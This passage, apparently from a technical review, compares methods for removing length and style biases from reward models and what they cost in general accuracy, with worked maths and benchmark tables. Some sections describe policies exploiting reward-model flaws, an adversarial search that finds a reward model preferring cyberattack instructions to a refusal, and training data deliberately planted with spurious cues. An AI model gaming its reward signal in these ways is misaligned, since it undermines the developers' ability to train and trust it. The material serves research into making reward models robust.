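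Completely erasing the contaminated direction then does predictable harm. With weights of (0.4, −0.3), a good answer beats a bad one of the same length by 1.2 points on average. The lead drops to 0.6 when the good answer is the long one and rises to 1.8 when it is the short one. In general, He and colleagues show that the lead is multiplied by 1 − β in pairs that follow the association and by 1 + β in pairs that reverse it, where β is the strength of the association (0.5 here).

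If scores within each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.85, the good answer wins 84 per cent of comparisons at equal length, 69 per cent when it is longer and 93 per cent when it is shorter. With as many long examples as short ones, pairs in which the good answer is longer outnumber those in which it is shorter by nine to one. Accuracy over all pairs is therefore 76 per cent, compared with 84 per cent without the penalty on style. In tests on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, the team's predictions of such losses tracked the measured losses.

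Their remedy is to estimate the direction among examples with the same task label. They tried it on chest X-rays, where 88 per cent of the images with a chest tube showed a collapsed lung, against 11 per cent of those without. Removing the information about tubes within each diagnosis recovered most of the diagnostic performance that ordinary LEACE had lost. The corresponding edit to a reward model would leave some correlation between score and length, because if long answers are better on average, they should score higher on average.

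Fein and colleagues built their length direction in a similar way, by comparing long and concise versions of the same correct solution. Even this comparison may not isolate length perfectly, because their instructions for the long version asked for more explanation and more detail at each step, which some readers would count as quality.

### How further training can overwrite other judgements

Fine-tuning doesn't require anyone to find a direction, but it can move the same weights too far. If the developer trains only the head, one step on a pair with score gap g adds ησ(−g)Δh to w, where η is the learning rate and σ is the logistic function. The gap of any other pair, with difference Δh₂, changes by

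ησ(−g)(Δh·Δh₂)

For pairs A and B the dot product is 1 × 1 + 2 × (−3) = −5, so every training step on B raises B's gap and lowers A's. If a developer trained on B alone, A's gap would fall from 2 to zero by the time B's had risen to 3.5. The loss on B would still be about 0.03, so further steps would make the model rank A wrongly. Including pairs like A in the training data counteracts this, because steps on A raise A's gap.

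Fine-tuning usually also changes the layers below the head, which changes the hidden states. This can make the model worse at scoring answers with no obvious similarity to the training pairs. Lamparth and colleagues cite recent work in which narrow training changed behaviour outside the training task, in ways that tests on that task couldn't predict. This is weaker evidence than directly measuring what repaired reward models lose, but it is a reason to test them on unrelated prompts.

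### Was the lost accuracy ever capability?

Some researchers argue that a reward model may lose accuracy when a bias is removed without losing any ability. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) make this case for their own length correction in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, because a model that ranked answers by length alone would be right on every pair where the preferred answer is longer.

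In Fein and colleagues' tests on school mathematics, their oldest reward model, based on DeBERTa, ranked a correct solution above a wrong one 83.7 per cent of the time when the correct solution was padded, but only 49.5 per cent of the time when it was concise. Removing the length direction cut the first figure to 46.6 per cent. The model could not judge the mathematics in these questions to begin with, so the 37-point drop was not a loss of that ability.

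The same thing can happen less visibly on a mixed benchmark. Take the invented reward model from the explanation of RM-Bench, which gives a bonus for richer style. It gets 90 per cent of pairs right when the better answer is one step richer and 45 per cent when it is one step plainer. If the better answer is richer in 60 per cent of a benchmark's pairs and plainer in the other 40 per cent, the model scores 72 per cent. Removing the bonus lowers the score to 70 per cent, although the model judges content as well as before.

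On that benchmark, though, style was useful evidence of quality, just as length was for a model that couldn't separate two answers by content. Whether the two points count as capability depends on whether style still predicts quality where the developer uses the model. It may when the model ranks a fixed collection of human-written answers, but this is much less likely when a policy can freely add style.

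In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) divide the features of an answer into spurious and generalisable ones, and say that an ideal reward depends only on the latter. On that view, removing a spurious feature loses nothing of value. Lamparth and colleagues regard features such as length as partly informative, so removing one entirely also removes some real signal. Their view fits ordinary answers better, since a fuller explanation is often more useful and usually longer.

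Pairs of answers matched on the unwanted feature, such as those in RM-Bench's Normal split, help to show whether a reward model has only lost a shortcut or has become worse at judging quality. A style bonus cancels out when both answers share a style, so removing it can't lower accuracy on those pairs. The contaminated three-coordinate edit, by contrast, reversed the ranking of two answers in the same style.

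## What does fine-tuning on counterexamples cost?

How much fine-tuning on counterexamples harms a reward model's general accuracy depends largely on what else the model trains on. Most researchers add the counterexamples to a full set of preference data and train a new reward model on the mixture. Its overall accuracy is usually within a few points of an ordinary model's, above or below, although it often falls in at least one domain. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, also tried fine-tuning a finished reward model on the counterexamples alone. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 68.75 to 51.51 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

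### Where the extra pairs come from

The most direct way to make a counterexample is to write the flaw into the rejected answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs from the reward models' own training data in which neither answer had a given flaw, such as needless jargon. GPT-4o then added the flaw to the rejected answer, which stayed labelled as rejected. A model that scores answers higher for jargon can reduce its loss on these pairs by scoring jargon lower. The developer has to know about each flaw beforehand and needs a separate set of rewrites for it.

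Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, used answers borrowed from other prompts, so they didn't have to name any flaw. Suppose one prompt asks about exercise, and two others, drawn at random, ask about bread and the Roman army. Each prompt has a chosen and a rejected answer, which makes six answers and 15 possible pairs. One is the original pair. Eight pair an answer about exercise with one about another topic, and the exercise answer is labelled the winner, even if annotators had originally rejected it. In the remaining six, neither answer is about exercise, and the pair is labelled a tie.

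A long, neatly formatted answer about bread keeps its length and formatting when it is paired with the exercise question and rejected. Features that chosen answers share, including features nobody has noticed, therefore also appear in rejected answers. In the original data, the chosen answer was longer about 60 per cent of the time, and the added pairs made the lengths of chosen and rejected answers more balanced.

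CROME, the method of Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, also adds pairs about quality itself. Gemini 2.0 Flash lists five attributes that make an answer good, such as factuality and relevance. It then rewrites answers to improve or spoil one attribute at a time, changing as little else as possible, and the better version wins. To teach indifference to style, CROME also places two answers under an unrelated question and labels them a tie. If their scores differ by Δ, the loss is

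−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

This is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 1.13 when they are two points apart, so training pulls them together.

Pathmanathan and Huang's method, REFORM, uses the reward model to search for its own mistakes. A policy trained to give good answers writes one token at a time. At each step, the search picks one of the five most likely tokens to lower the reward score while keeping the text fairly fluent. The result should be a good answer with a low score. A second policy, trained on reversed preferences, writes bad answers while the search raises their scores.

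One answer found this way, misspelt and full of stray capitals, refuses to help with a cyberattack on a financial institution. The reward model gave it −1.21, below the 2.08 it gave an answer describing how to carry out the attack. The researchers ran the search only for the 5 per cent of training pairs with the lowest loss, because earlier work suggested that such pairs influence the model most. They added variants that reversed the model's ranking to the training set, which grew by 10 per cent.

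*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different flaw in reward models, whose verdicts change when the wording changes but the meaning does not. The benchmark makes 28 kinds of change to RewardBench's pairs, including paraphrases, typos and shorter variable names in code. In RewardBench, every correct maths answer happens to put its result in a LaTeX box, and every wrong one puts it under an "Answer" heading. One of the changes swaps these two formats, which could cut a reward model's accuracy from over 95 per cent to 73 per cent.

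To make a reward model steadier, the team had Llama 3 70B paraphrase every answer in the training data, then trained a model to minimise

(r(y) − s)² + α(r(y) − r(ỹ))²

where s is the answer's rating in the data, ỹ is the paraphrase and α is 10. If the model correctly scores an answer at 3 but gives its paraphrase 2.5, the first term is zero and the second is 2.5. These examples carry ratings, not preferences, but they do the same job as a tie between two answers that differ only in wording.

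### New reward models can gain on average and lose in particular domains

Three of these methods have RewardBench results broken down by section. In each case, the researchers trained the new reward model from a language model, not from a finished reward model, and compared it with one trained only on the original data.

| Method | Training data | RewardBench average | Sections that fell |
|---|---|---|---|
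| RRM | 700,000 pairs, enlarged to 2.4 million | 80.61 → 84.15 | Reasoning (−4.0), Chat (−1.3) |
| CROME | About 60,000 pairs, enlarged to about 210,000 | 81.22 → 87.84 | Chat (−0.4) |
| Paraphrase consistency | Rated conversations, plus a paraphrase of each answer | 83.9 → 80.2 | Safety (−5.7), Chat Hard (−4.2), Chat (−3.1), Reasoning (−1.7) |

The RRM and CROME figures are for a version of Gemma-2-9b-it that reads two answers together and picks one. The averages in the last row are plain means of the four sections. Wu and colleagues weighted the pairs differently from the benchmark's own scoring, so their figures can be compared only with each other.

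RRM's higher average comes mainly from Chat Hard, which rose from 51.54 to 65.57. Reasoning fell from 94.58 to 90.62, so the model's error rate on code and maths rose from 5.4 to 9.4 per cent. If every pair within a section counts equally, the model judged about 64 more pairs correctly in Chat Hard and about 57 fewer in Reasoning. The average doesn't reflect how close those numbers are, because it gives both sections the same weight although Reasoning has three times as many pairs.

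Liu and colleagues suggest that irrelevant features matter less in maths and code. That could explain why RRM did not improve results there, but not why it made them worse. This may be because about 1.7 million of the 2.4 million training examples only train the model to recognise whether an answer belongs to the prompt. In these examples, a program with a bug is still better than an answer to an unrelated prompt, so the model does not learn to find the bug.

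The domain that gets worse can change with the training data, so a developer can't predict it from the original RRM results. Srivastava and colleagues trained RRM again on about 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference collection, and averaged three runs. This time the Reasoning score rose from 85.88 to 87.27 and the Safety score fell from 77.48 to 74.70. When they built the same model to score each answer separately, both section scores rose.

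CROME's losses are much smaller. Srivastava and colleagues compared it with an ordinary reward model in six settings, using three language models and both ways of judging. In all six, CROME's Chat score was lower, by 0.3 to 1.5 points, and its scores on the other three sections were higher. One pair in Chat is worth 0.28 points, so the losses amount to between one and about five pairs.

CROME also scored slightly lower than the ordinary model on held-out UltraFeedback pairs (74.02 per cent against 74.55), but higher on a reconstruction of reWordBench (72.71 against 59.97). The ordinary model may have learned to rely on stylistic cues that help only on UltraFeedback, which would explain this pattern, but the half-point difference is weak evidence.

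Paraphrase training is the clearest case of accuracy given up for robustness. The abstract of *reWordBench* reports that it roughly halved the accuracy drop on Chat Hard when the wording changed. The full results also show a loss on the original pairs in every section:

| Section | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy on altered pairs | Drop between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 90.5 | 78.3 → 82.6 | 15.3 → 7.9 |
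| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 66.4 | 54.1 → 57.7 | 16.6 → 8.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 78.9 | 75.3 → 73.1 | 9.2 → 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 84.9 | 65.9 → 69.1 | 20.7 → 15.8 |

On Chat Hard, the accuracy drop from the original pairs to the altered ones shrank, but more than half of that reduction came from lower accuracy on the original pairs. On Safety, all of the reduction did, because accuracy on the altered pairs also fell. A model that guessed at random would show no drop, which is why Wu and colleagues say the drop should be considered alongside a measure of quality.

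They prefer accuracy on the altered pairs as that measure, since reward models may have overfitted to the benchmark's original form. The boxed maths answers support their view for Reasoning. But using the altered pairs doesn't remove the loss in Safety, where accuracy fell on both the original and altered pairs. They attribute that loss to the training data, HelpSteer2, which has no explicit safety examples. However, it has no explicit code or maths examples either, and accuracy on altered Reasoning pairs still rose by three points.

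The team also tried a milder version that treated each paraphrase as one more training example with the same rating. Its accuracy on the original pairs was 0.6 to 4.8 points lower than the ordinary model's, a slightly smaller drop in each section than with the consistency penalty. But it was also less robust, doing worse than the penalty version on the altered pairs in every section.

REFORM has no published scores on a general benchmark. When a new Mistral 7B model was trained on the original data plus the extra pairs, accuracy went from 63.28 to 62.69 per cent on Anthropic's Helpful–Harmless data and from 68.75 to 67.01 per cent on PKU Beavertails, a safety collection. Each test had 512 pairs, so the differences are about three pairs and nine. They could easily be noise, but tests this small could also miss a real loss of a few points, and neither measures performance on code or maths.

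In return, the model coped better on average when Pathmanathan and Huang padded answers or repeated or misspelt their harmful words, though not when they capitalised those words. It was also more robust on average than RRM, which needed a training set eight times the original size. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) likewise reports that adding adversarial examples to the training data made reward models harder to hack and improved the policies trained with those models.

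### When do extra pairs raise general accuracy?

CROME probably does well because its pairs contain new information about quality. Gemini needs information about factuality to make an answer less factual, and the reward model learns from the resulting pair. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini with the open model Gemma-3-27B-IT, the RewardBench average fell from 87.84 to 85.15 and the reWordBench score fell from 72.71 to 67.90.

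Both scores were still well above the ordinary model's, and the researchers take this as a sign that CROME's strength comes from the causal method. But Gemma-3-27B-IT is still a teacher three times the size of the reward model. Separating the method's effect from the teacher's would require comparing CROME with a model trained on the same number of ordinary pairs labelled by Gemini.

RRM's average also rose, even though the method adds no new judgements about quality. The benchmark may explain much of this rise. Its Chat Hard section includes well-written answers to a slightly different question, and training on RRM's borrowed answers gives the model good practice at rejecting those. Part of the general benchmark therefore tests what RRM specifically trains for. Reasoning is a better test of whether RRM harmed the rest of the model's judgement, because the wrong answers there are usually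 on topic.

Paraphrases can only train the model to ignore differences between answers, and sometimes those differences matter. Srivastava and colleagues warn that a rewrite can accidentally change an answer's content. If a paraphrase drops a small but important qualification, the consistency penalty trains the model to ignore that qualification. This could explain the fall on Chat Hard, where small differences often determine which answer is better, although Wu and colleagues did not test that explanation.

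Even within CROME, different versions did best on general accuracy and on robustness. Training with ties between answers to an unrelated question gave the highest RewardBench average. The best reWordBench result came from ties in which Gemini rewrote the rejected answer to match the chosen answer's content while keeping the rejected answer's style. Every version with ties beat the version without them.

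The gains from RRM and CROME are also a poor guide to what a developer would see with a strong reward model, because a weak model makes many more mistakes for the extra pairs to correct. Most of the ordinary models that RRM and CROME improved on scored around 80 or lower on RewardBench, far below the leading reward models. The largest gain in these experiments came from Gemma-2-2B, whose Reasoning score rose from 46.74, which is below chance, in the ordinary version to 85.42 with CROME.

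### Repairing a finished reward model

Bharadwaj and colleagues started with four strong, finished reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters and fine-tuned each on 500 to 1,500 counterexamples. They mainly measured how often a model disagreed with the human majority about pairs in which one answer had the unwanted feature.

| Feature | Change in disagreement (points) | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
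| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the first two improvements are clearly different from zero. The researchers attribute the results in the last two rows to over-correction. Before the repair, the models chose structured answers about as often as people did and flattering ones less often, so there was no excess to remove. The counterexamples still taught the models to choose such answers less, because the structure or flattery was always in the rejected answer. Pairs in which a list improves a good answer would have had the opposite effect.

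General accuracy fell only slightly, as far as anyone can tell. When the team treated length, jargon and vagueness together, the average RewardBench score fell by about 0.9 per cent. They published only the average, so if three of the four sections had stayed level, the fourth could have dropped by some 3.6 points, almost as much as Reasoning did under RRM.

Pathmanathan and Huang's repair did far worse, and its training data may be the reason. They fine-tuned the finished model only on the failures that their search had found. Training steps are largest on pairs that the model ranks wrongly, so every example caused large updates at first, and there were no ordinary pairs to counteract them. The researchers also tried penalising the model for moving its last hidden state away from the original, but accuracy reached only 52.32 per cent.

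A new model trained on the mixture scored 67.01, but that run differed both in starting afresh and in including the ordinary pairs. Fine-tuning the finished model on the same mixture would show which difference mattered more. Bharadwaj and colleagues' results suggest that a finished model can keep its general capability after a repair, at least a light one. Liu and colleagues, who edit the reward head with HARVE, report that their edits outperform fine-tuning baselines.

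### Limiting what the model forgets

The usual protection is *replay*, which means mixing examples from the original training data into the new set. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026), which describes the further training of a large language model, calls it simple and effective. The team also had the unmodified model generate new examples of the abilities they wanted to keep. A reward-model developer could similarly have the old model label fresh pairs, though those labels would carry the old model's bias.

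*Learning What to Fail On* (2026) varied the ratio of adversarial to original examples. Performance improved substantially in all three test settings once the mixture contained a moderate amount of original data. In *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), half the training data for a policy was general preference data, and the policy's average score on six general benchmarks hardly changed. The researchers did not isolate how much of that stability was due to including the general data. No one seems to have varied the ratio in a comparable way for reward models.

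The reward-model studies used very different data mixtures. Original pairs made up about 29 per cent of the final data for both RRM and CROME, and 91 per cent for REFORM's newly trained model. Bharadwaj and colleagues added 250 ordinary examples to 750 counterexamples for structure and jargon, but added no ordinary examples for the other features. The share of original pairs alone doesn't predict the losses, since RRM and CROME had about the same share but very different results on Reasoning.

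In this kind of repair, replaying a large share of the original pairs can also teach the model its bias again, because it learned the bias from those pairs. RRM and CROME partly deal with this by discarding extra examples that an ordinary reward model already handles well. Liu and colleagues ran their first model on half of the possible extra examples, about 4.9 million, and kept the roughly one-third where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2.

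Low-rank adapters (LoRA) limit how the weights can change. The original weight matrix stays fixed, and training adjusts two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, an adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Bharadwaj and colleagues used rank 16. Pathmanathan and Huang trained reward models with rank 1,024, which restricts the changes much less because an adapter for the same matrix would have half as many adjustable numbers as full training. The two studies also differ in many other ways, so their results can't be attributed to the difference in rank.

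A lower learning rate makes each update smaller, and fewer passes through the data mean fewer updates. Liu and colleagues used a rate of 10⁻⁶ and found that a single pass worked best. Bharadwaj and colleagues made three passes at 2 × 10⁻⁵, but they used a small set of examples and trained only the adapters.

With early stopping, the developer tests the model at intervals on held-out pairs and keeps the last version before accuracy starts to fall. The two answers in each pair should have a similar length and style. Otherwise accuracy may fall only because the bias is going away, which would make the developer stop too soon.

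### Policies trained on the repaired reward

Pathmanathan and Huang used REFORM's newly trained reward model in three ways: to choose the best of 16 answers, to train a policy with PPO (a reinforcement-learning algorithm), and to label pairs of answers for DPO. By Gemini's ratings, the resulting answers were about as harmless as those from the ordinary reward model, or slightly more so. They were also just as readable. With PPO, answers to the same prompt became slightly less varied in meaning but not in wording, and with DPO they became slightly less varied in both.

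These tests involved fairly mild optimisation. The researchers stopped PPO early and point out that all three methods keep the policy close to a starting model that rarely writes misspelt or oddly capitalised text. The policies therefore had little chance to exploit the flaws that REFORM repairs. The results suggest the repair did no harm, but they don't show that it delays the point at which more optimisation makes answers worse.

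RRM's effect on policies was much larger. Liu and colleagues trained one DPO policy with the ordinary reward model and one with RRM, then compared both policies' answers with GPT-4's on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended chat. RRM raised the length-corrected win rate from 33.46 to 52.49 per cent and shortened the average answer from 2,416 characters to 1,723. It also raised the MT-Bench score from 7.27 to 8.31. Liu and colleagues focused mainly on open-ended answers, so it remains unclear whether the reward model's four-point loss on Reasoning made the policy worse at code or maths.

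## What do debiasing losses and reweighted training data cost?

Debiasing losses and reweighted data both correct the reward model during training. ODIN and InfoRM, both from 2024, introduced ideas that later losses develop. ODIN gives the reward model one head for quality and another for length, and penalises linear correlation between the quality score and length. Developers then use only the quality head. InfoRM compresses the reward model's hidden state so that it keeps little beyond what helps predict people's choices. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, object that this loss doesn't target any particular bias, and length does help predict those choices.

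Later methods remove more of the bias. At the strongest settings, two of them raised accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard split by 14 to 17 points but lowered it on the Easy split by about 14, so the overall score barely changed. Milder settings caused smaller drops. On a second general benchmark, reweighting lowered scores by between no measurable amount and 6.5 points.

### Fitting the length bias, then removing it

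ODIN's penalty treats every extra word as if it were worth the same amount. Zhao and colleagues designed FiMi-RM to learn the shape of the length bias before removing it. They begin by training an ordinary, biased reward model. A small second network then sees only the number of tokens in each answer, and learns to output a number r̂ that rises and falls with the reward model's score. In effect, r̂ is the part of the score that length alone can predict. In the last stage, the reward model minimises

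−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) + |ρ(r, r̂)|

where ρ is the Pearson correlation over a training batch, which is zero when two quantities have no linear relationship. The two networks take turns to train, eight steps at a time, so the small one keeps up with whatever length bias remains.

The fitted curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, so a linear length penalty fits it badly. If length added one point over the first 100 tokens and nothing afterwards, a penalty of 0.01 points per token would subtract five points from a 500-token answer that had gained only one from its length.

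Zhao and colleagues tested the method on about 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's Helpful–Harmless data. The chosen answer was the longer one in 58 per cent of these pairs.

| Base model | Reward model | Longer answer is better | Shorter answer is better | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 80.72 | 56.88 | 70.14 |
| | ODIN | 78.61 | 59.50 | 70.08 |
| | FiMi-RM | 73.60 | 65.70 | 69.75 |
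| Gemma2-9B | Ordinary | 80.86 | 47.63 | 66.42 |
| | ODIN | 76.81 | 56.69 | 67.81 |
| | FiMi-RM | 69.07 | 66.38 | 67.34 |

FiMi-RM lost 7 points on Qwen and nearly 12 on Gemma in cases where the longer answer was better. Zhao and colleagues interpret these drops as the loss of a shortcut rather than of ability.

Their figures allow a rough test of the claim, if we assume that each score gap is a judgement of content plus a fixed bonus for the longer answer, and that the judgements follow the same normal distribution in both groups of pairs. The ordinary Qwen model's accuracy is 80.72 per cent in one group and 56.88 per cent in the other, which puts the average gap 0.87 and 0.17 standard deviations above zero. The bonus raises one of these figures and lowers the other by the same amount, so it cancels out of their average, 0.52, which corresponds to 69.9 per cent accuracy between answers of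 equal length. The same calculation gives 69.8 per cent for FiMi-RM. For Gemma, it gives 65.8 per cent before the repair and 67.7 per cent after.

On these assumptions the claim holds, since losing the length bonus would explain the whole drop. A direct measurement on pairs of equal length would be more convincing, because long and short answers may well differ in content in ways the calculation ignores. The test data also come from one collection of chat conversations, so they can't show whether the fix made the reward model worse at judging code or maths.

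Zhao and colleagues concede that people often prefer detailed answers for good reasons, and that the right correlation between length and reward may not be zero. On both base models, ODIN removed less of the length bias and had slightly higher accuracy over all pairs. The gaps are small (0.33 points on Qwen is about 16 pairs), but they give no reason to think that removing all of the bias is best for ranking answers like these.

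### Penalising information about the bias

Li and colleagues' method, DIR, replaces correlation with *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Mutual information is zero only when the two quantities are independent, so it also detects nonlinear relationships.

Exact mutual information is too hard to compute here, so DIR estimates it with a small classifier, q. The classifier sees Δh, the difference between the two answers' hidden states, and guesses a label b, such as whether the chosen answer is the longer one. The reward model minimises

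−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) + λ[log q(b | Δh) − average of log q(b′ | Δh)]

where b′ runs over the labels of all the pairs in the batch and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the chosen answer is longer in half the pairs, and q gives the correct label a probability of 0.9. The first logarithm is −0.11, the average is −1.20, and the penalty is 1.10. If q can do no better than 0.5, the penalty is zero. Training alternates between improving the classifier's guesses and changing the hidden states so that it guesses worse.

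A score computed from the hidden states can't contain more information about length than they do, so hiding length from q also hides it from the score. This constraint is stricter than needed to remove length from the score, and it may also remove information the head could have used, for instance to tell a thorough answer from a padded one.

Li and colleagues trained reward models on about 80,000 preference pairs and tried seven values of λ from 0.1 to 10. Their RM-Bench results for two of these are:

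| Penalty strength | Easy | Normal | Hard | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 88.93 | 73.59 | 47.88 | 69.35 |
| λ = 10 | 74.85 | 71.29 | 64.41 | 70.18 |

The stronger penalty raised Hard accuracy by 16.5 points and cut Easy accuracy by 14.1. It appears to have improved the total by 0.8, but the reported total for λ = 1 is 69.35, while its three split scores average 70.13. If the split scores are right, the two penalties' totals are practically equal.

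The result was clearer on RewardBench, where accuracy peaked at λ = 1 and dropped significantly at λ = 10, which Li and colleagues describe as over-correction. The 2.3-point fall on RM-Bench's Normal split also suggests over-correction, because a length bonus should matter much less when both answers have the same style. RM-Bench's total was still highest at λ = 10, so a developer's choice of λ would have depended on which benchmark they used for tuning.

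At λ = 1 the penalty does little harm to general accuracy. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained on data in which 40 per cent of the pairs had the words "Yes, you are right" planted in one answer, usually the chosen one. Compared with ordinary training, a penalty on length raised Hard accuracy from 39.9 to 44.3 per cent and lowered Easy and Normal by 0.4 points each. Adding a second penalty, on the planted phrase, brought Hard to 46.9, Normal to 75.1 and Easy to 88.0. The overall score was 67.3 with no penalty, 68.4 with the length penalty and 70.0 with both. Part of this gain depends on how badly the researchers had corrupted the data, because a reward model that relies less on the planted phrase should judge content better.

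They also planted false preferences for bold text and lists in about 2 per cent of another training set. DIR reduced the resulting bias from about 90 per cent to near the ideal 50. Compared with the ordinary model, it lost 5.3 points on the easiest section of RewardBench and gained between 6.5 and 8.7 on each of the other three. But deleting the false examples, which ought to be harmless, lowered all four section scores by 3.7 to 7.6 points. Scores may therefore vary too much between single training runs for DIR's gains to be reliable.

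### A low correlation can hide a large bias

Researchers often report the correlation between score and length to show that a debiasing loss worked. On RM-Bench, DIR at λ = 1 reduced this correlation from 0.533 to 0.468. Ye and colleagues got it close to zero with PRISM, a loss that penalises correlation with several features at once, including length, tone and sycophancy.

Yet PRISM scored 90.6 on Easy and 46.9 on Hard, while DIR, with a much higher correlation, scored 88.9 and 47.9. Both started from 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models, though they used different training data. Both did far worse on Hard, where the better answer has the plainer style.

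This is probably because the correlation covers answers to different prompts. A programming question needs a longer answer than a question about a capital city, and a model may score answers to one kind of question higher than answers to the other. Changing that difference in scores affects the correlation but not how the model ranks two answers to the same prompt, which is what a reward model is for. The gap between Easy and Hard accuracy measures the bias more directly.

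It is hard to establish from RM-Bench how much general capability PRISM loses, because Ye and colleagues compared it with models trained on other data. RewardBench offers a fairer comparison, with an ordinary model built from Llama 3 8B using the same data framework. PRISM scored 0.7 points lower than that model on Chat, but 3.2 points higher on Chat Hard, 3.3 higher on Safety and 6.7 higher on Reasoning.

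### Losses that don't name a bias

Batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR) tackles over-optimisation without targeting a specific feature such as length. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to the magnitude of the hidden state, h. Since the score is r = w·h, doubling every number in h doubles the score without changing h's direction. When the magnitude of h varies too widely between answers, the model gives some unfamiliar answers extreme scores.

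The Bradley–Terry loss does little to prevent this, since it is the same for scores of 102 and 100.5 as for 0.75 and −0.75. BSR adds a penalty when the scores in a training batch don't sum to zero, which applies to the first pair but not the second. Extreme positive and negative scores could still cancel out in one batch, but they are unlikely to do so in every random batch.

*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* reports that batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR) improved accuracy on unseen inputs in four tests, and beat the best earlier 8-billion-parameter models by more than 5 per cent on difficult preference tasks. This suggests that limiting extreme scores need not damage general judgement. However, BSR cannot directly remove a bias that appears at ordinary scores. If a padded answer scores 1.0 and a better, shorter one scores −1.0, the sum is already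 zero, so BSR applies no penalty.

Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, found another imbalance in ordinary training. Each update to the head is proportional to Δh, the difference between the two responses' hidden states, so pairs with similar hidden states cause smaller updates than pairs with very different ones, even when the model is equally wrong about both. Correct code and the same code with one bug are usually close together, for example, while a refusal and a compliant answer are far apart. On RewardBench, Reasoning pairs were the closest and produced the smallest updates.

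NormBT divides each pair's loss by the distance between its two hidden states, then multiplies it by a running average of that distance to keep the overall scale steady. This reweights the training pairs without adding or deleting any. It raised accuracy on Reasoning by more than 5 per cent, and here it helped with the fine distinctions a debiased model has to make once it can no longer rely on style.

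### Patterning: a weight for every training pair

*Patterning in Practice* also changes how much each pair counts, but it works backwards from a benchmark result the developer wants. Wang and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model from Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 preference pairs, then asked which pairs made it do well on RM-Bench's Easy split and badly on the Hard one.

The team could have answered this directly by retraining the model once for each pair, but that would have taken far too much compute. Instead, they made many slightly different copies of the trained model using a form of gradient descent with added random noise, which changes the weights while keeping them close to the original and reasonably good on the training data. They recorded each copy's loss on every training pair and on each RM-Bench split.

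If the copies that do better on a certain pair also tend to do better on the Hard split, giving that pair more weight should reduce the Hard loss. The covariance between the two losses measures this tendency. Wang and colleagues call the resulting quantity a *susceptibility*:

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

Here φ is the loss on a benchmark split, ℓ is the loss on one training pair and L is the average loss over the training data. Suppose three copies of the model have Hard losses of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and their losses on the pair are 0.1 below L, equal to L and 0.1 above L. The covariance is 0.0067, so χ is −0.0067. The negative sign means that giving the pair more weight should lower the Hard loss.

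The next step is to find weights that produce a desired change, written dμ. With three benchmark losses and 74,508 pairs, countless sets of weights would do. The *pseudo-inverse*, a standard tool of linear algebra, picks the set that changes the weights least, measured by the sum of squared changes. It gives pair j the weight

ρⱼ = 1 + α × χⱼᵀ(χχᵀ)⁻¹dμ

where χⱼ lists the pair's susceptibilities, the matrix χ collects those lists for all the pairs, and α sets the strength of the intervention. The middle factor corrects for the overlap between benchmark losses that tend to move together.

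This invented example has two benchmark losses, Easy and Hard, and four training pairs. The goal is to raise the Easy loss by 1 and lower the Hard loss by 1, with α set to 1.

| Training pair | Effect of more weight on Easy loss | Effect of more weight on Hard loss | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −1 | 1.5 |
| B | −1 | +1 | 0.5 |
| C | +1 | +1 | 1 |
| D | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Pair A gains weight because its effect matches the target exactly, while B loses weight because its effect is the opposite. D improves both splits and would be useful in any training set, but it gains no weight because the target specifies *worse* results on Easy.

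The real target also required giving up performance on Easy, with values of (2, −1, −2) for Easy, Normal and Hard. Some pairs got negative weights. For these, Wang and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected answers and used the weight's absolute value, a practical fix that the theory doesn't quite justify. They then trained a new reward model from the original language model on the reweighted pairs.

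### Three targets or fifteen

The team also tried a finer target covering fifteen losses, one for each of the Easy, Normal and Hard splits in five categories: chat, code, maths, harmful requests, and harmless requests that sound harmful. In each category, the target was to raise the Easy loss, lower the Hard loss by the same amount and keep the Normal loss unchanged.

The ordinary model scored 87.6 on Easy, 70.6 on Normal, 42.4 on Hard and 66.9 overall, and 77.4 on RewardBench 2. The table gives the changes from those scores, in percentage points, averaged over five training runs. It includes a milder version of the three-loss target, (4, −1, −2) with α reduced from 250 to 100.

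| Target | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three losses | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 | −0.4 | −1.4 |
| Three losses, milder | −6.8 | −0.8 | +9.2 | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| Fifteen losses | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 | +1.7 | −4.3 |

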